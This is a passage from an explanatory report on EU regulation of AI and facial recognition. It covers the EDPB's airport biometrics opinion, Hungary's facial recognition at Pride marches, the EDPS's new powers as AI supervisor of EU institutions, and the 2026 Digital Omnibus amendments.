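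Opinion 11/2024, adopted in May 2024 at the request of the French DPA, deals with airports that use facial recognition to speed up bag drop, security and boarding. Only passengers who had signed up would take part, so this is not the remote identification that the AI Act restricts. The EDPB examined where the airport would store each passenger's facial template:

| Storage option | EDPB's conclusion |
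|---|---|
| Only on the passenger's own device | Acceptable in principle |
| In a central airport database, encrypted with a key that only the passenger holds | Acceptable in principle |
| In a central airport database under the operator's control | Not compatible with the GDPR |
| In a cloud under the control of the airline or its provider | Not compatible with the GDPR |

With the acceptable options, a thief who broke into the airport's systems could not read the templates without each passenger's device or key. With the others, one breach could expose everyone, and people cannot change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. The EDPB added that airports should not use biometrics to check identity where the law does not require an identity check. It thus tolerated facial recognition when people choose it and keep control of their data, a more precise position than the sweeping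 wording of 2021.

### The rules in practice since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives one example of an illegal practice, a mobile police camera that uses facial recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the guidelines, two trained people must separately confirm a live match before police act on it.

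Results may still vary widely between countries, since each decides in its national law whether to use the exceptions and for which offences. In Italy, facial recognition under the AI Act became a political dispute in July 2026, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026).

Hungary has provided the most serious test. In March 2025 its parliament changed the law to let police ban Pride marches and other LGBT events, on the basis of a 2021 law that restricts minors' access to content about homosexuality and gender. People who attend a banned event risk a fine of up to €500, and police may use facial recognition on suspects in any petty offence, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The changes took effect on 15 April, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026).

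Police would clearly violate Article 5 if they identified marchers live, because attending a march is not on the list of serious offences and a fine is far below the four-year threshold. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who monitors the AI Act, concluded that the plan breached both the Act and data protection rules (Zsiros, 2025, *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*). A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that the plan's legality depended on whether police used real-time or retrospective recognition (Biometric Update, *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*).

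Whether Article 5 applies depends on whether police identify people live or from recordings, which an outsider can hardly determine. Hungarian rights groups warned in a submission published by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) that authorities could identify march participants almost in real time. A delay of a few minutes would probably count as live. If police processed the images a week later, Article 5 would not apply, and the rules on recordings had not taken effect. A marcher would receive the same fine either way, which is why the EDPB and the EDPS had rejected the distinction between live and later identification in 2021.

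Police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but the city's mayor held it as a municipal event and hundreds of thousands marched, the largest turnout in its history, according to *World Report 2026; Hungary*. The threat of facial recognition may still have kept some people away. Observers saw facial recognition vans at the Budapest march and at Pride in Pécs, according to *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* by ECNL, a civil society organisation. These sightings show that police had the equipment on site but don't establish that they used it to identify anyone live.

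Civil society groups repeatedly asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings under the AI Act. A year after the law passed, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's 2021 law in 2026 and found a breach of the GDPR, among other violations. That case did not concern facial recognition.

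A new Hungarian government took office in May 2026. Police accepted the Budapest Pride planned for 27 June, although the 2025 provisions were still in force (HVG, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*, 2026). On 13 October parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law (Lavers, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*, 2026). Human rights groups welcomed the vote but saw decisive gaps (Bayer, *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, 2026). Removing those provisions would not in itself end the police power to use facial recognition for petty offences, which covers jaywalking as well as banned marches.

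## The EDPS as AI supervisor of the EU institutions

The Commission's 2021 proposal put the EDPS in charge of supervising AI in the EU institutions. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed this in their joint opinion but asked for clearer powers, because the draft did not make clear whether the EDPS would have the full powers of a market surveillance authority. EU product safety law expects such authorities to test product samples in laboratories, which has little in common with auditing how an institution handles personal data. The Commission had planned some funding, but the two bodies wrote that the new duties needed far more money and staff. They also asked for a guarantee of independence, objecting that the draft did not require AI supervisors to be independent and even obliged them to report to the Commission on some of their work.

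The EDPS and the EDPB also wanted every member state to appoint its data protection authority (DPA) as the national AI supervisor. DPAs were already applying data protection law to AI, and most systems under the AI Act would process personal data. Under this arrangement, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would deal with one authority instead of two.

### What the AI Act gave them

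Article 74(9) of the final AI Act settled the question of the EDPS's powers by making it the market surveillance authority for the EU institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. Article 70 requires AI supervisors to work independently, impartially and without bias, although data protection law sets a higher standard, "complete independence". The EDPS and the EDPB had also complained that the Commission would chair the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, and could veto the Board's rules of procedure. Under Article 65, a member state's representative chairs the Board instead, and the EDPS attends as an observer.

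Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told a working group of the European Parliament that member states must choose a DPA, or another authority that meets the same conditions, to supervise certain high-risk systems in areas such as border management and justice. They may choose freely which national authority supervises everything else.

The EDPB therefore repeated its request in Statement 3/2024, adopted four days after the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities* gives the adoption date as 16 July 2024. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* reports the EDPB's argument that DPAs already had experience with AI's effects on fundamental rights and should become market surveillance authorities in certain cases.

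Several member states gave their DPAs a role, but others did not. Wiewiórowski said the most important reason was the scope of "the market". He did not elaborate, but Fazlioglu (2026) points out in *EU AI Act* that the AI Act is a product safety law, while the GDPR directly protects individual rights. The AI Act covers face recognition, but also AI in lifts, toys and medical devices. DPAs know a great deal about databases of faces but little about lift safety, and governments already had authorities that inspect products such as lifts. This objection hardly applies to the EU institutions, which mostly use AI for their own administrative work.

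### The EDPS's powers

The EDPS now describes itself on its website as the EU's "independent data protection and AI authority". It has several distinct tasks:

| Role | Legal basis | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 74(9) | Checks AI systems that EU institutions use, and can order them to correct or withdraw a system |
| Notified body | AI Act, Article 43(1) | Assesses certain biometric systems before EU institutions put them into service |
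| Data protection authority | EUDPR | Decides whether an institution may use personal data in an AI system |
| Observer on the AI Board | AI Act, Article 65(2) | Comments on how member states and the Commission apply the Act |

As market surveillance authority, the EDPS can demand documents, enter premises and inspect systems without notice. As a notified body, it assesses systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. In some cases an institution may assess such a system itself.

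Article 100 lets the EDPS fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. The maximum for companies is much higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The EDPS's fines also go into the EU budget, which funds most of the institutions. An order to stop using a system is therefore probably the stronger threat.

Suppose that Europol wanted software to search recorded footage for a suspect's face. This would be post identification, which is a high-risk use. Before Europol put the software into service, the EDPS might have to assess its accuracy, documentation and provisions for human oversight. The EDPS could also inspect the software once it was in use. Under data protection law, the EDPS would also have to decide whether Europol may carry out such searches.

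Responsibility is harder to divide when national police supply the footage and Europol runs the search. In its plan for 2026 and 2027, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (known as the Compass), the EDPS calls such systems "hybrid" and expects to need legal clarification.

### One office in several roles

For most products that need outside approval, such as lifts, a testing organisation certifies the product and a separate public authority checks it later. The EDPS does both jobs for the biometric systems of EU institutions. If a face recognition system it had approved turned out to be unreliable, the EDPS would have to investigate it, and a finding against the institution would also expose the EDPS's own mistake. The Compass acknowledges that the double role "poses additional challenges" for independence.

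In 2021 the EDPS and the EDPB argued that a third party should generally check high-risk systems before they reach the market. Lawmakers let most providers in the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, assess their own systems, but made an exception for many biometric systems. They gave the EDPS the job of assessing those biometric systems for the EU institutions.

As a result, the EDPS may have to approve the kinds of system it wanted to ban. An agency could suspect it of looking for reasons to refuse, while campaigners could take an approval as an endorsement. The assessment leaves limited room for such a refusal or endorsement, because it only establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements, not whether anyone should use it. The EDPS and the EDPB stressed in 2021 that a high-risk system is not automatically lawful, since its user must also comply with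 data protection law. The EDPS could therefore approve Europol's search software and then forbid a particular use of it as disproportionate. That would be legally consistent, although the public might find it confusing.

The EDPS's main response so far has been to set up a separate AI unit in October 2024. Wiewiórowski told Parliament that the unit is organisationally independent from the staff who handle data protection. Sonia Perez Romero leads the unit, which combines officers from other units with new recruits, whom the EDPS could hire because Parliament helped with its budget.

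This separates AI supervision from data protection, but the unit is responsible for all of the office's powers under the AI Act, so it both approves biometric systems and carries out later checks on them. The Compass promises "functional separation" between these two tasks "when required", and an appeals procedure. The same Supervisor will still oversee both tasks, however far the EDPS separates them.

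Wiewiórowski told Parliament that the office was also considering how to govern cooperation between its AI and data protection sides, including by changing its rules of procedure. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents from market surveillance authorities if they need them for their work. The EDPS has listed itself as one of these authorities for the EU institutions, along with the European Ombudsman and the authority for European political parties. If the AI unit obtained confidential files about a Europol system, for example, the rules on cooperation would have to determine when data protection staff could see them. The EDPS is also subject to the AI Act when it uses AI itself, and the Act names no other authority to supervise it.

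### What the EDPS has done so far

In 2025 the EDPS asked the roughly 80 bodies it supervises which potentially high-risk AI systems they were using or developing. The voluntary exercise identified more than 100 AI systems. The high-risk uses were concentrated in recruitment and employment, and in policing, borders and justice. Some systems were commercial products and others were built in-house. Generative AI was a dominant technology, and institutions have since told the EDPS that they are exploring AI agents.

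The true number is probably higher. The Compass refers elsewhere to "hundreds of AI systems" that the EDPS will have to supervise, though this may include low-risk ones. Participating institutions also had to recognise that a system might be high-risk before they could report it, which is not always easy with a tool bought as part of a larger software package.

Before the AI Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025, the EDPS sent the institutions a formal letter telling them to check whether they used any banned practice, stop it immediately and report the outcome. No institution reported a banned practice, and Wiewiórowski told Parliament that he was pleased.

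The replies show only that no institution admitted to a banned practice. A personnel department might, for example, use interview software that rates candidates' "engagement" from their facial expressions. This could amount to emotion recognition at work, which is illegal, but the department might regard the software as an ordinary recruitment tool and honestly report nothing. An institution that had dropped a dubious system before replying could also report nothing. Finding such cases takes inspections, complaints or whistleblowers. In the Microsoft 365 case, the EDPS needed a formal investigation to establish that the Commission had broken data protection law.

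Most of the other work has been preparation and advice:

- **A network of AI contacts.** Institutions appoint staff to share experience and warn the EDPS of new problems. The network held its third meeting in February 2026.
- **A sandbox pilot.** A regulatory sandbox lets an institution develop and test an AI system under the supervisor's guidance before using it in earnest. Article 57(3) makes this optional for the EDPS, which launched a pilot in 2025 to find out whether it had the staff and technical skills to run a proper one.
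- **Visits to Frontex and Europol.** EDPS staff visited the EU's border and police agencies, which work in one of the two areas with the most high-risk uses. These were study visits to prepare for supervision, not inspections.

Wiewiórowski called this a "soft approach to enforcement". It made sense while few of the rules applied, and the EDPS's small new team probably learned more from cooperative institutions than it would have from hostile ones. But the EDPS has been able to impose fines since August 2025, and the AI Act's market surveillance rules have applied since 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 the EDPS did not appear to have announced a formal case or fine under the AI Act, so its independence as an AI supervisor remains untested.

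The Compass suggests that capacity could be a problem. It lists staff, technical equipment and money among the main challenges, and says the EDPS still has to establish procedures for audits, complaints and fines.

### The 2026 reform

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time, it wanted to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems and simplify other rules. It also wanted to give its AI Office sole responsibility for more AI systems.

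In *Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and EDPS supported simplification but warned against weakening people's rights. In the accompanying press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), EDPB Chair Talus welcomed simpler procedures for small companies but insisted that DPAs keep "a central role" wherever personal data are involved. Wiewiórowski was more concerned with his own office's position. He wanted the AI Office's role clearly defined so that it would not affect the independent supervision of the institutions. The AI Office is part of the Commission, one of the institutions the EDPS supervises.

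Parliament and the Council adopted the reform on 8 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) met the two bodies' requests to varying degrees:

| Request in January 2026 | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Confirm in the binding articles that the AI Office does not supervise EU institutions | Only in recital 31 |
| Make the EDPB an observer on the AI Board | Not granted |
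| Involve DPAs in the AI Office's sandboxes | Granted |
| Keep public registration of systems on the high-risk list that their providers consider harmless | Kept, with fewer details |
| Allow the use of sensitive data to correct bias only where strictly necessary | Granted |
| Keep the duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Weakened to a duty to support their learning |
| Minimise delays to the high-risk duties | Delays of 12 to 16 months |

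Lawmakers thus accepted several requests about safeguards but neither of the two about the bodies' own standing. They also separated the two types of sandbox, which was another request according to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal*. The EDPS may run sandboxes for EU institutions, and the AI Office may run them for the systems it supervises.

The binding text does not mention the EDPS, but this matters less than it first appears. The new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office "exclusive" responsibility for a system, such as a chatbot, built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both. Organisations that only use the system are covered only if they belong to the same group as its provider. If an EU agency buys a chatbot from an AI company, the AI Office supervises the company and the EDPS still supervises the agency.

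The AI Act is unclear about who supervises an EU institution that develops both the model and the system, though one more sentence in Article 75 would have settled this. If the Commission trained its own language model and built a drafting assistant on it, a literal reading of Article 75(1) would make the AI Office the only supervisor, so the Commission would be supervising itself. Recital 31 explicitly rules this out, and Article 74(9) still names the EDPS as supervisor. A recital cannot override a binding article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, so the EDPS would have the better argument.

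The high-risk duties for biometrics, recruitment, policing and border control now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Compass covers 2026 and 2027, so the rules for most of the high-risk uses in the EDPS's survey will start to apply in its last month. Until then, the EDPS can enforce the bans and certain transparency rules, but it cannot require an agency to meet the Act's standards for risk management or human oversight. Institutions also do not yet have to submit biometric systems for approval.

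Many existing systems will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system that a public authority already uses when the duties begin has until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases have until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027. In 2021 the EDPS and the EDPB opposed long exemptions for systems already in use. The delay gives the EDPS time to recruit specialists and write its procedures, but people these systems assess at a border or in a job application will wait longer for protection.

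The reform also added a ban to the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers providers that release a system without reasonable safeguards against such use, and people who use AI for this purpose. The EDPS enforces it within the EU institutions.

### What the EDPB does

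The EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act, as Wiewiórowski told Parliament. DPAs can still act against an AI system that breaks data protection law, even if the system is not high-risk and their country has put another body in charge of the AI Act.

The EDPB's influence therefore comes mainly from its guidance. Its December 2024 opinion on AI models concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so data protection law may continue to apply to it after training. Companies also need to know how the GDPR fits with the AI Act. For example, a bank may need data on customers' ethnicity to test whether its credit software disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the GDPR generally prohibits it from using such data. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows such tests if other data, including artificial data, would not work, and if the bank restricts access to the ethnicity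 data and deletes them afterwards. The bank must still comply with the GDPR, and its DPA can check whether the test was strictly necessary.

The EDPB told the AI Office in November 2024 that it was working on guidelines on how the two laws fit together, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB response on the role of data protection authorities*. By January 2026 the guidelines had become a joint project with the Commission, which they planned to complete later that year.
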